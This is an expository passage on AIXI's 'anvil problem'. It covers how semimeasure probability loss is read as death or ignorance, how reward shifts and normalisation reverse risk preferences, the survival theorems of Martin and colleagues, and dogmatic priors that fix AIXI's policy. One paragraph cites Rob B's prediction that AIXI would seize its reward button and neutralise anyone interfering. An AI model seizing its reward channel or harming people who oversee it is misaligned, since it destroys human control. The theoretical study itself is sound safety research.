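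$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \dots\right) = 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac23.$$

AImu chooses the safe policy. The risky policy's value is a third of the reward for the risky action, so if that reward were greater than 3, AImu would take the risky action at every step, even though its chance of receiving a tenth percept would be less than one in a thousand. Non-negative rewards make the agent avoid a pointless death, but they do not stop it from giving up its survival for a large enough reward.

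After action 2 only one percept is possible, the one with a reward of 2, and normalising the environment raises its probability from 1/2 to 1. The risky policy then appears to give a reward of 2 at every step for ever, so its value rises from 2/3 to 2 and the agent chooses it. In the real environment it still earns only 2/3 on average.

Lowering the rewards has a similar effect. If every reward falls by $c$, the safe policy is worth $1 - c$. The risky policy is worth $(2-c)/3$, because its $S^\pi$ is 1/3. The risky policy is better when $c$ exceeds 1/2.

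| Version of the environment | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Wyeth and Hutter define it | 1 | 0.667 | safe |
| 0.5 subtracted from every reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0.6 subtracted from every reward | 0.4 | 0.467 | risky |
| Normalised | 1 | 2 | risky |

In the third row both rewards are positive (0.4 and 1.4), so the reversal doesn't require the negative rewards of Theorem 8. An engineer who lowered every reward by the same small amount, keeping them all above zero, could turn a cautious agent into a reckless one.

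Both reversals have the same explanation. Suppose the end counts as a reward of $r^d$ at every later step, where the standard formula has 0. The risky policy spends two thirds of its discounted future after the end, so its value is

$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\, r^d.$$

This exceeds the safe policy's value of 1 when $r^d$ is greater than 1/2. Subtracting 0.6 from every reward while leaving the end at 0 raises the end by 0.6 relative to the rewards, which is above that threshold. Normalisation corresponds to $r^d = 2$, which gives dying the same value as continuing to collect the risky reward.

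The shift is easy to guard against because, as Martin and colleagues point out, the designer can add an explicit death-state and choose its reward. If the designer adds the same constant to that reward and all the others, the value of every policy changes equally.

In Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, the designer can assign a utility to every history, including those that end. They require the utility function to be continuous, which here means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, with no discounting, the agent can press a button once and receives $1 - 1/t$ if it presses at step $t$, so waiting one more step is always better. A death-state with a discounted reward satisfies the condition, because death affects utility less the later it comes. A penalty for dying that is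 equally large whenever death occurs violates the condition, so their proof does not guarantee that an agent with this penalty has an optimal policy.

### Rewards received before the end

All these values come from the recursive formula, under which the agent keeps what it earned before the end. Hutter's original, iterative formula for an agent with no final step treats those earnings differently. For a given policy and history, write $p(e_{t:k})$ for the probability that the hypothesis gives to the percepts from $e_t$ to $e_k$. Apart from the factor $1/\Gamma_t$, which both formulas share, the two values are

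$$\text{recursive:}\quad \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k \sum_{e_{t:k}} p(e_{t:k})\, r_k,$$

$$\text{iterative:}\quad \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_{t:m}} p(e_{t:m})\,(\gamma_t r_t + \dots + \gamma_m r_m).$$

The recursive formula multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching the step at which it arrives. The iterative formula adds up the rewards first, multiplies the total by the probability of the whole sequence up to step $m$, then takes the limit as $m$ goes to infinity. If a sequence ends at any step, the iterative formula drops its entire total, including rewards the agent had already received.

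Leike and Hutter prove with a small example that an agent using the iterative formula may fail to maximize its expected reward. At the first step the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. With discount weights of $2^{-t}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the recursive values are 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent should take the reward of 1. The iterative values are 0 and 0.005, so the agent takes the tiny reward. It would do the same if the first action led to a reward of 1 at every step for a million steps before the environment ended.

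Leike and Hutter describe the iterative formula as one that "conditions on surviving forever", but it does not divide by the probability of surviving, as conditioning in the usual sense would. If a gamble ends the agent at once half the time and otherwise gives it a reward of 1 at every step for ever, its iterative value is 1/2, whereas a normalised agent, which takes its survival for granted, would value it at 1. With non-negative rewards, an iterative agent is more averse to its end than a recursive one. It values the risky policy in the perilous environment at 0, because an agent following that policy has no chance of surviving for ever.

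With negative rewards, the iterative formula cancels earlier punishments in the same way. A thousand steps with reward −1 followed by the end are worth 0, the same as an immediate end. A recursive agent would prefer to end at once, while an iterative agent would be indifferent between ending now and ending later.

Leike and Hutter write $V$ for the iterative value and $W$ for the recursive one, while *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* swaps the letters. Leike and Hutter preferred the recursive formula mainly for its computability, and they declined to discuss whether it is reasonable to give the environment a chance of ending. The choice between the formulas matters little for the anvil argument because, with rewards between 0 and 1, both formulas give smashing a value of 0 under a hypothesis on which it stops all percepts.

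### Missing probability as ignorance

So far, this section has treated the missing probability as a real chance that percepts stop. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they propose to treat it as ignorance. On their reading, a program that stops producing output makes no prediction about what comes next, just as a weather forecast that ends on Friday doesn't imply that there will be no Saturday.

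Wyeth gives more reasons to doubt the death interpretation in an informal essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, which calls it "a little forced". AIXI assigns a relatively high probability of ending to histories that are easy to describe, because a short program can identify them and stop there. The destruction of the agent's hardware may be one such point, since it can happen only once. But many other points, such as the millionth step, are just as easy to describe and have nothing to do with danger. AIXI may also foresee its destruction without expecting its percepts to end. It might predict a black image, or a view of the room in which its actions no longer have any effect. Wyeth imagines the time after their own death in much the same two ways, and finds it hard to say that AIXI's prediction would be wrong. Wyeth's later post about the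 paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, repeats that the death interpretation lacks sufficient justification.

If the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent has a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions all compatible with what it knows. A semimeasure $\nu$ gives each event a minimum probability, and its credal set contains every proper measure that respects all these minimums. In the perilous environment, after the first risky action, the percept with a reward of 2 has probability 1/2 and the other half is unassigned. One member of the credal set places that half on futures with a reward of 2 at every step, another on futures with a reward of 1 at every step, and others on mixtures of the two.

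An agent with a whole set of distributions needs a rule for choosing between policies, and Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral, a way of taking averages when probabilities do not add up. One can compute the ordinary average of a non-negative quantity by taking, for each threshold $b$, the probability that the quantity is at least $b$, and adding these probabilities up over all thresholds:

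$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db.$$

The Choquet integral applies the same method to a semimeasure. Unassigned probability counts towards a threshold only if every possible continuation would reach that threshold, so the result is the lowest average that the credal set allows. Wyeth's essay describes a malevolent being named Murphy, who assigns the unassigned probability after each history to the continuation that is worst for the agent. The agent then chooses the policy that does best against Murphy.

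If rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. The Choquet integral then equals the recursive value, for much the same reason that Theorem 5 holds. The standard agent therefore behaves the same whether we interpret its missing probability as death or as ignorance, but the two interpretations describe its beliefs differently. If the missing probability is ignorance, a program that stops after the anvil lands no longer represents the end of the agent's percepts, and only hypotheses such as the one with endless zeros still predict anything about what follows.

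The two readings lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. The perilous environment gives only rewards of 1 or 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy's Choquet value is therefore higher than its recursive value. The worst Murphy can do after the break is give a reward of 1 at every step, so $r^d$ is 1 in the formula for the risky policy and the policy's Choquet value is 4/3. This is more than the safe policy's value of 1, so the agent takes the risk. If 0 is added to the possible rewards, the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

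However, shifting the rewards no longer reverses the preference between policies. Subtracting $c$ from every possible reward lowers the value of Murphy's worst continuation by $c$ too, so every policy loses exactly $c$. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and 0.6 is subtracted from each, the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky policy about 0.07. The recursive formula gives the risky policy 0.467, which ranks it above the safe one.

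For the same reason, the Choquet integral cannot reproduce the suicidal agent of Theorem 8, which seeks death because an end valued at 0 is better than any negative reward. The Choquet integral treats an end as the worst possible continuation. If rewards run from −1 to 0, that continuation is −1 forever, so the agent has reason to avoid the end. More generally, a designer who assigns utilities to finite histories can make an end better than every possible continuation, and no worst-case average over continuations can express that preference. Such preferences also make the value harder to compute, since the Choquet value stays lower semicomputable under fairly mild conditions, while the standard value with negative rewards generally does not.

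Treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify expecting the worst. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic about the unknown, and thinks the ignorance reading gives some support to normalisation, which gives the unassigned probability to the programs that are still making predictions. Normalisation also helps when an adversary controls part of a sequence, because the normalised mixture can learn to predict certain other parts that the unnormalised mixture fails to predict. But in the perilous environment, normalisation selects the most optimistic member of the credal set, in which the risky action always gives a reward of 2.

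A commenter on Wyeth's essay gives a reason why agents in particular should be somewhat pessimistic. AIXI steers towards outcomes with high reward, but it can't steer what it can't predict. Unpredictable outcomes are therefore likely to be about average, which is worse than what the agent could achieve where it has control. This would justify valuing the unknown below the agent's usual reward, though not necessarily at zero. How far below matters in the perilous environment, because the agent stays cautious there only if it values what follows the break at less than 1/2 per step.

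## How probable would AIXI think its own end?

AIXI's mixture contains hypotheses on which its percepts stop or turn into endless zeros, but these may have too little weight to matter. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that the shortest program for an agent's past experience won't contain a special rule that this experience never required, such as an instruction to halt or to print a null signal forever once the anvil lands. A program that prints the same past percepts without the rule is shorter.

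Suppose the program that continues is $\ell$ bits long and the one that ends is $c$ bits longer. Their starting weights are $2^{-\ell}$ and $2^{-(\ell+c)}$, so the odds of the ending program against its rival are

$$\frac{2^{-(\ell+c)}}{2^{-\ell}} = 2^{-c}.$$

Both programs give the same probabilities to everything that happens before the anvil lands, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step and the odds between them stay the same. If one program is ten bits longer, its odds against the other are 1 to 1,024. If it is twenty bits longer, they are about 1 to a million. In the street example, program C kept its odds of 1 to 8 against program A for the same reason.

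Xia answers with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. A Solomonoff predictor should consider it quite likely that the next terms are 2 and then zeros forever, so it can expect an endless null signal despite never having seen one. Rob B replies that a real agent's rewards do not decline so steadily. They have risen and fallen many times, and every bad spell has ended. Rob B compares the agent to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them in implausible ways all morning, and who must estimate the chance that the next attempt at toast will end the universe.

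The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the size of $c$ and on whether the program that continues is the shorter one.

### The cost of an ending at an arbitrary moment

For one kind of ending, a theorem gives the cost. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a sequence of $n$ ones and calculates how probable Solomonoff's prior makes a zero at the next step. Apart from a constant factor, the answer is

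$$M(0 \mid 1^n) \approx 2^{-K(n)},$$

where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$. A program that prints $n$ ones and then zeros for ever has to specify $n$, which takes about $K(n)$ bits on top of a fixed amount of code. A program that prints $n$ ones and then loops in silence costs about the same.

For most $n$, $2^{-K(n)}$ is less than $1/n$, so after about a million ones, the chance of a break at the next step is usually below the constant times one in a million. The chance can be higher when the number of ones has a short description. Hutter points out that the prior gives doom a higher probability on day $2^{20}$ than on a comparable random day, and mildly defends this by citing the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. These spikes cannot be too large or too frequent, because the chances of a break over all $n$ have a finite sum.

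Bensinger's conclusion is a theorem for such sequences, because only the number of steps marks the moment of the break. With a falling anvil, however, a program that simulates the laboratory already contains the anvil and the computer, so it can tie the ending to an event ("when the computer breaks") instead of a step number. The code for this is the same length whether the break comes after ten steps or a billion. The odds of the program with this ending therefore stay at $2^{-c}$, whereas the odds of a break at an arbitrary step fall to about one in a billion after a billion steps.

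This assumes that the leading hypotheses simulate the agent's hardware. In the comments under *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth reports that Hutter expects an agent to form a model of its hardware by watching itself through its own camera, much as people see their own hands when they write. The model might leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's actions. Wyeth also sees no reason why a program that stops producing output could not sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

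### Which program needs the extra code?

Rob B claims that for every program with a realistic view of the agent's hardware, there are simpler ones that match its account of the past and then make unrealistic predictions. Cyan had the opposite intuition, arguing that a program in which percepts continue after the hardware is gone needs extra code to treat that hardware as special. A program that applies the same physics to the agent's computer as to everything else would therefore be shorter.

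The commenter itaibn0 replied that every hypothesis with any weight must treat that piece of the universe as special, because it contains the agent's inputs and actions. Cyan answered that there are two kinds of special treatment. An agent can learn that its percepts come from a particular machine, which fits a realistic view of the world, or it can assume that the percepts would continue without the machine, which is false.

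Dividing a hypothesis into physics and a reading rule makes the lengths easier to compare. Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) makes a similar division. One program generates the world, another locates the observer in it and extracts what the observer sees, and the best theory is the one with the smallest total length. Without the second program, the simplest theories would be useless. A very short program can write out 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on through all the binary numbers, and the resulting string contains a complete record of our universe. But specifying where that record starts takes about as many bits as writing it out.

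So itaibn0 is right that every hypothesis of this form needs a reading rule. The bits needed to specify the basic rule don't count towards $c$, however, because the programs that end and the programs that continue both need them. Instead, $c$ depends on how the rule behaves when the thing it reads no longer exists.

Suppose the agent's computer holds the latest percept in a sensor register, a row of memory cells, and the reading rule copies the register to the output tape at every step. At least three kinds of rule would fit everything the agent has seen:

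| How the rule reads the register | What it finds after the anvil | What the agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| It searches the simulated world for an object that fits the register's description | Nothing, so the search never finishes | No more percepts |
| It measures the voltage in each cell and reads a low voltage as 0 | No voltage in any cell | Zeros for ever, including zero reward |
| It records the state of the matter at a fixed place in the laboratory | Dust, air or the anvil | Static, with erratic rewards |

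The search rule needs no halt instruction, because an endless search prints nothing anyway. Here the extra code would be needed to keep the percepts coming, by specifying what to print when the search fails. This supports Cyan and makes $c$ negative.

The voltage rule produces Bensinger's endless null signal without any extra code. But if the hardware uses a low voltage for 1, the matching rule will return only ones from the dead register, and the agent will expect the highest possible reward forever.

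The rule that reads a fixed place supports itaibn0's view. Percepts continue after the anvil falls because the program keeps reading the place where the register used to be, without exempting the computer from physics.

None of these rules predicts that the agent will go on seeing the laboratory as before. A program that predicted this could replace the camera and register with a viewpoint, as video games do. It would calculate the light that reaches a certain point in the room and print the result as an image. It might well be shorter than any of the programs in the table because it leaves out the camera's electronics. An anvil can't break the viewpoint, so the program would keep predicting images of the room after the anvil fell. Bensinger's argument depends on a competing program of this kind.

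A bare viewpoint can lose weight before the anvil falls, unlike a rule whose predictions differ only afterwards. Suppose the viewpoint program is 30 bits shorter than the register program, so it starts with odds of about a billion to one in its favour. The camera sometimes develops a fault, such as a dead pixel after a knock. The register program predicts each fault from the state of the hardware, while the viewpoint program gives it a probability of 1/1,024. Each fault reduces the viewpoint program's odds by a factor of 1,024, or ten bits. After three faults the two programs are level, and after a fourth the register program is favoured by 1,024 to 1.

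AIXI can therefore learn from minor damage that its percepts come from a breakable machine, as Cyan thought. But it will not necessarily learn what follows when the machine is gone, because the three reading rules agree while the register is intact. A fault that disables part of the register could help AIXI distinguish between the rules, but a rule can also treat partial and total destruction differently.

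### The reference machine

The number $c$ also depends on the choice of universal machine, since each machine has its own Solomonoff prior, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) emphasises. One machine may have a short built-in instruction that searches until it finds something, and another may have one that returns a zero when nothing is there. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, but that number can easily be larger than $c$.

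If adding an ending makes the program ten bits longer on one machine and five bits shorter on another, the odds of that ending are 1 to 1,024 on the first and 32 to 1 on the second. In ordinary prediction, such differences fade as data accumulate, but here they persist because the two hypotheses differ only in what follows an event the agent has not yet been through. Someone hostile could choose a machine to exploit this, but even two reasonable choices can differ in which hypothesis they make more probable.

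The mixture also adds up the weights of all programs that make the same predictions, so the length of the shortest one doesn't determine the odds by itself. If eight programs predict the ending, and each is ten bits longer than a single program that predicts continuation, the combined odds of the ending are 8 to 1,024, or 1 to 128. Neither Bensinger nor Cyan calculates $c$ for any machine. They disagree about which kind of program is likely to be short, and the answer depends on both the reading rule and the machine.

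### What survival teaches

An agent's estimate of its chance of dying can also change as it survives. Martin and colleagues, who define death as missing probability, prove three theorems about this. They call an environment safe if it loses no probability after any history, and risky otherwise.

By Theorem 9, if the true environment $\mu$ is computable and safe, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero with probability one, whatever actions it takes. The proof uses the fact that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities. In a safe environment, the true probabilities of the possible percepts add up to one, so the sum of AIXI's probabilities tends to one as well. The shortfall from one, which is AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, therefore tends to zero.

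For a deterministic environment, one of Hutter's bounds limits how much AIXI can overestimate its chance of dying. At each step, the mixture's shortfall is 1 minus the probability it gives the correct next symbol. Summed over all time, the shortfall is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the starting weight of the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying is part of the shortfall, so it can exceed one per cent on at most about 69,300 steps.

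Theorem 10 compares a risky environment $\mu$ with its normalised twin $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but with no chance of death. Martin and colleagues assume that the twin is also among the agent's hypotheses. They prove that the ratio of the agent's belief in $\mu$ to its belief in the twin never rises. After any percept, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio by the probability $\mu$ gave that percept, divided by the probability the twin gave it. Since the twin got its probability by dividing by the chance of survival, the factor is just that chance, $1 - L$, where $L$ is the loss at that step. After $t$ steps,

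$$\frac{w_\mu(t)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(t)} = \frac{w_\mu(0)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(0)} \times (1-L_1)(1-L_2)\cdots(1-L_t).$$

If the risky hypothesis gives a one-half chance of death at each step, every step the agent survives halves the odds of that hypothesis. After ten steps the odds have fallen 1,024-fold, the same penalty as ten extra bits of code. Smaller risks also add up. If the chance of death is one per cent per step, surviving a thousand steps cuts the odds by a factor of about 23,000.

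If the two hypotheses were the only ones and started out equally probable, the agent would now put its chance of dying at the next step at 1 in 2,050. In the risky environment the true chance is still 1 in 2. Only the agent's death would be evidence for $\mu$, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent experiences only histories in which it has survived.

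The update is still the correct response to the evidence. Imagine 2,048 such agents, half in the risky environment and half in its safe twin. After ten steps, about one agent survives in the risky environment and all 1,024 survive in the safe one. A survivor who believes it is safe will be right 1,024 times out of 1,025, because nearly all the agents the belief would have misled are dead. If the starting odds favoured the twin too strongly, the belief would be less reliable, and no survivor would find evidence to correct those odds.

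### When nobody survives for ever

Theorem 11 extends Theorem 9 to risky environments. If $\mu$ is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying still tends to zero with $\mu$-probability one, for any sequence of actions. Martin and colleagues add that this happens regardless of the true chance of death.

The proof squares the differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the normalised twin, adds them up over all steps, and averages the total over the histories that $\mu$ may produce. Since $\mu$ never gives a history more probability than the twin does, this average is at most what it would be if the twin were the true environment. The twin is a computable proper measure, so by Solomonoff's theorem the average is at most $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$. AIXI's predictions therefore converge on those of the twin, which never lose any probability.

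The difficulty is the phrase "with $\mu$-probability one". A limit as $t$ goes to infinity describes only an agent that lives for ever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories together, in which the probability of a finite history is the probability lost at its end. Suppose every step carries a one-half chance of death. Death then has probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. These probabilities add up to one, so the infinite histories together have probability zero and the theorem is only vacuously true.

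The averages in the proof also don't show whether AIXI learns anything here, because the total error would be finite either way. By the eleventh step, only 1/1,024 of the probability is left on histories that continue, so even a large error would add almost nothing to the total.

If survival for ever has a positive probability, the theorem describes real survivors, but the danger they face must also shrink to zero. The chance of surviving a history's dangers is the product of all the factors $1 - L_t$ along it. That product stays above zero only if the losses have a finite sum, which forces them to tend to zero. For example, if the chances of death are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all agents live for ever. AIXI's estimate of the chance that its next step is fatal also tends to zero on those histories, so it is correct in the limit. With the measure that Wyeth and Hutter define, this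 holds for almost all infinite histories in any risky environment.

Martin and colleagues have in mind a mistake made by agents that survive for a long but finite time. The middle step of their proof covers these agents because it bounds the errors under the twin rather than under $\mu$. When the chance of death is the same on every history, the histories of agents that survive $n$ steps in $\mu$ are distributed exactly as they would be in the twin. By the bound, the survivors' predictions then differ from the twin's by a limited total amount over those $n$ steps, however large $n$ is. Most long-lived agents will therefore come to expect very little danger, even if the next step is as dangerous as the first.

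### The cliff

All three theorems concern only the actions the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this limit with an environment that has two actions. The first is always safe and returns the same percept every time. The second is a jump off a cliff, which always kills the agent before any percept arrives. They assume that AIXI never jumps, so its history repeats the safe action and its percept forever, and $\mu$ loses no probability along that history.

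The formula for Theorem 10 multiplies the odds by one at each step, so AIXI never becomes less confident that jumping kills. It comes to expect that it will live forever on its present course, but it could become sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving.

In this example, the normalised twin is undefined after the jump, because $\mu$ gives every percept there a probability of zero and normalising would mean dividing zero by zero. Any hypothesis that agrees with $\mu$ about the safe action and predicts some percept after a jump can take the twin's place. There are many such hypotheses, and their odds against $\mu$ depend on program length and don't change with safe steps. If $\mu$ is ten bits longer than one of these rivals, its odds against that rival are 1 to 1,024 at the start and the same after a million safe steps. The example shows that AIXI can keep a belief in its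 mortality, but not that this belief is strong to begin with.

Surviving smaller risks can weaken the belief, though perhaps less than Theorem 10 suggests. Suppose AIXI has to walk along the cliff edge, and gives equal weight to three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Chance that a walk kills | Chance that a jump kills | Weight before | Weight after 20 walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are dangerous | 1/10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
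| Neither is dangerous | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Only the jump is dangerous | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Twenty safe walks reduce the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by a factor of about eight. If these were the only two hypotheses, AIXI's probability that a jump kills would fall from 50 to 11 per cent. The third hypothesis predicted every walk as well as the second did, so with all three included the probability falls only from 67 to 53 per cent. Further safe walks would bring it closer to 50 per cent but never below.

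## Does it follow that AIXI would smash its hardware?

In their cliff example, Martin and colleagues assume that AIXI never jumps. But AIXI compares the total reward it expects if it jumps with the total it expects if it doesn't, so its choice depends on more than the probability it assigns to death.

### When smashing has the higher value

Let $v$ be the value of carrying on, meaning the value of the best plan that doesn't smash the hardware now. AIXI's hypotheses then fall into three groups:

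- On hypotheses with a total weight of $p$, smashing leads to silence or to endless zeros, so it is worth 0.
- On hypotheses with a total weight of $q$, smashing pays $g$ more than carrying on, so it is worth $v + g$.
- On all the others, smashing makes no difference, so it is worth $v$.

The value of a plan is the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses, so smashing is worth

$$p \cdot 0 + q(v+g) + (1-p-q)\,v \;=\; v + qg - pv.$$

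AIXI therefore smashes its hardware if $qg > pv$ and leaves it alone if $qg < pv$. In the earlier toy case, $v$ and $g$ were both 0.5, $q$ was 0.02 and $p$ was 0.01, so AIXI smashed its hardware.

The derivation treats $v$ and $g$ as the same on every hypothesis. If they vary, weighted averages replace them. A hypothesis on which smashing merely lowers the reward counts against smashing in proportion to the loss.

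No reward exceeds 1, so $g$ can be at most $1 - v$. The better the agent's present situation, the more weight the promising hypotheses need:

| Value of carrying on ($v$) | Largest possible gain ($g$) | Smashing wins only if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $q$ is more than a ninth of $p$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $q$ is more than $p$ |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $q$ is more than 9 times $p$ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $q$ is more than 99 times $p$ |

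An AIXI that earns almost no reward is thus the most at risk of smashing its own hardware. At the other extreme, Rob B predicts in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI would seize control of its reward button and neutralise anyone who might interfere. That would be a disaster for those people, but an agent that already expects the highest reward at every step has nothing to gain by smashing its hardware.

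### Promises of reward also cost bits

Bensinger's extra-bits argument is that $p$ is small, because a program that ends the agent's percepts is longer than one that continues them. But the condition compares $p$ with $q$, and the same argument applies to $q$. In Bensinger's example, the agent has never experienced a heap of reward at the bottom of a cliff either, so a program that predicts one needs code that the agent's past did not require.

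Suppose the program on which nothing changes has a rival that is $c$ bits longer and predicts no more reward, and another that is $d$ bits longer and predicts a gain. If these three are the only programs that matter, then $q/p = 2^{c-d}$, and AIXI smashes its hardware if

$$c - d > \log_2 \frac{v}{g}.$$

Suppose again that $v$ and $g$ are both 0.5. If $c = 20$ and $d = 25$, the agent thinks there is only about a one-in-a-million chance that smashing will end its rewards, but it refrains because it thinks a gain is 32 times less likely than that. If $c = 2$ and $d = 1$, it gives the loss a probability of one in seven but smashes anyway, because it gives the gain a probability of two in seven.

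The theory does not determine which of $c$ and $d$ is larger. For example, under the rule that reads percepts from voltages, a dead register can mean endless zeros or endless maximum reward, and the two programs may be equally long. Which program fits the agent's history depends on how the engineers wired the machine.

In one special case, symmetry slightly favours leaving the hardware intact. Leike and Hutter mention a "symmetric" prior, which favours neither high nor low rewards. Suppose that replacing every reward $r$ with $1 - r$ never changes a hypothesis's weight, that the agent has received exactly 0.5 at every step, and that its later actions don't affect its rewards. Then every hypothesis on which smashing raises the reward is cancelled by a mirror image with the same weight, equally consistent with the history, on which smashing lowers the reward by the same amount. Nothing cancels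 a program that goes silent after smashing, because reversing its rewards still leaves it silent. Any weight on such programs therefore counts against smashing, provided that the expected reward for carrying on is still 0.5. Normalisation would remove this advantage, and any past reward other than 0.5 would break the symmetry.

### Indifference, attraction and experiment

AIXI is exactly indifferent only if $qg = pv$. Its mixture gives some weight to hypotheses on both sides, so an exact tie would be a coincidence, but a near-tie is quite plausible. In the example with $c = 20$ and $d = 25$, smashing is worse than carrying on by less than one part in a million. AIXI maximises exactly, so it would still carry on, but an approximation that may fall short of the best value by a thousandth could choose either action.

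A small $p$ also makes an agent careless. Suppose an anvil is already falling, and stepping aside would cost the agent $k$ in value. It steps aside only if

$$pv - qg > k.$$

With $v = 0.5$, $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0$, AIXI would give up at most 0.0005, a thousandth of its prospects, to save its hardware. This is close to the behaviour that Yampolskiy and Fox describe, and the extra-bits argument supports it because it requires only a small $p$. The stronger claim, that AIXI would pick up an anvil, also requires $q$ to be large enough compared with $p$.

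Yudkowsky's phrase "just to see what happens", quoted by Fox, suggests experimentation as a third motive. Rob B likewise describes jumping off the cliff as the test a prudent Bayesian would run. AIXI values information only because it can improve later choices, and the values in the condition already include that benefit.

A test's appeal depends mainly on what happens if it fails. For example, an agent might have a job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a button that may give 1 at every step forever. The current step carries 1% of the remaining discount weight.

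- If a failed press costs one step's pay and the agent can then go back to work, failure costs 0.005 and success gains 0.5. Pressing is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about one per cent.
- If a failed press ends all reward, failure costs 0.5, and the chance of success must exceed one half.

Giving more weight to the distant future reduces the loss from the first experiment, but not from the second. If AIXI underestimates $p$, it underestimates how much it would lose by jumping off the cliff.

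A Bayesian agent eventually stops experimenting, even when an experiment would sacrifice little reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, explains a theorem by Orseau and Leike to this effect. The agent decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected payoff doesn't justify further exploration. It may leave the anvil untested for that reason, whatever it believes about the anvil.

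### Universal machines that dictate the answer

The weights $p$ and $q$ depend on the universal machine, and Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors* how far this dependence goes. Their "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any policy out of fear. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. Then there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one after every history $h$ that meets two conditions:

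1. The agent has followed $\pi$ throughout $h$.
2. The value of continuing to follow $\pi$, calculated with the original mixture, is greater than $\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that one of the percepts has a reward of 0.

The proof adds one hypothesis, $\nu$, which copies the predictions of $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$ it sends the agent to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

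$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$, whatever the agent perceives. If it departs from $\pi$, it expects no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so departing is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. This is less than $\varepsilon$, while following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$ by the second condition, so the agent keeps following $\pi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 99 per cent sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, and it never tests this belief because it never departs.

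*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single punishing hypothesis with a punishing copy of every environment. Each copy behaves identically to the original while the agent follows $\pi$, punishes any departure from $\pi$, and gets much more weight than the original.

To make AIXI smash its hardware, let $\pi$ be the policy of working for a hundred steps and then smashing it. Leike and Hutter note that a policy's value under a universal mixture is always above zero. There are only finitely many histories of up to a hundred steps, so one can choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the value of $\pi$ after each of them. Under the resulting mixture, smashing the hardware is the only optimal action for an AIXI that reaches step 101. AIXI smashes it because it expects zero reward forever if it leaves the hardware intact, not because it expects a large reward for smashing it,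 so $v$ is close to 0.

The opposite policy, to work and never smash, has a dogmatic prior too. A milder prior can also protect the hardware without dictating the rest of the agent's behaviour. It puts half its weight on $\xi$ and half on a hypothesis that copies $\xi$ until the agent smashes its hardware, then gives reward 0 forever. Smashing then has a value of at most 1/2, whatever the agent experiences while its hardware is intact, so the agent won't smash it as long as carrying on has a value above 1/2. But the designer would have to write a program that recognises smashing, which brings back Rob B's objection about listing every pattern of pixels that might precede a fatal accident.

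So some universal machines make AIXI smash its hardware and others make it refrain, and a proof that AIXI does either would have to say which machines it covers. Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic machines unnatural, but such machines are hard to exclude as contrived. On a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$, programs written for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits. The ordinary machine can also simulate the dogmatic one with a program whose length depends mainly on how complicated $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ are, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. Requiring short translations in both directions would limit the bias, but one would still have to choose the machine from which to measure. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural machine by how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist.

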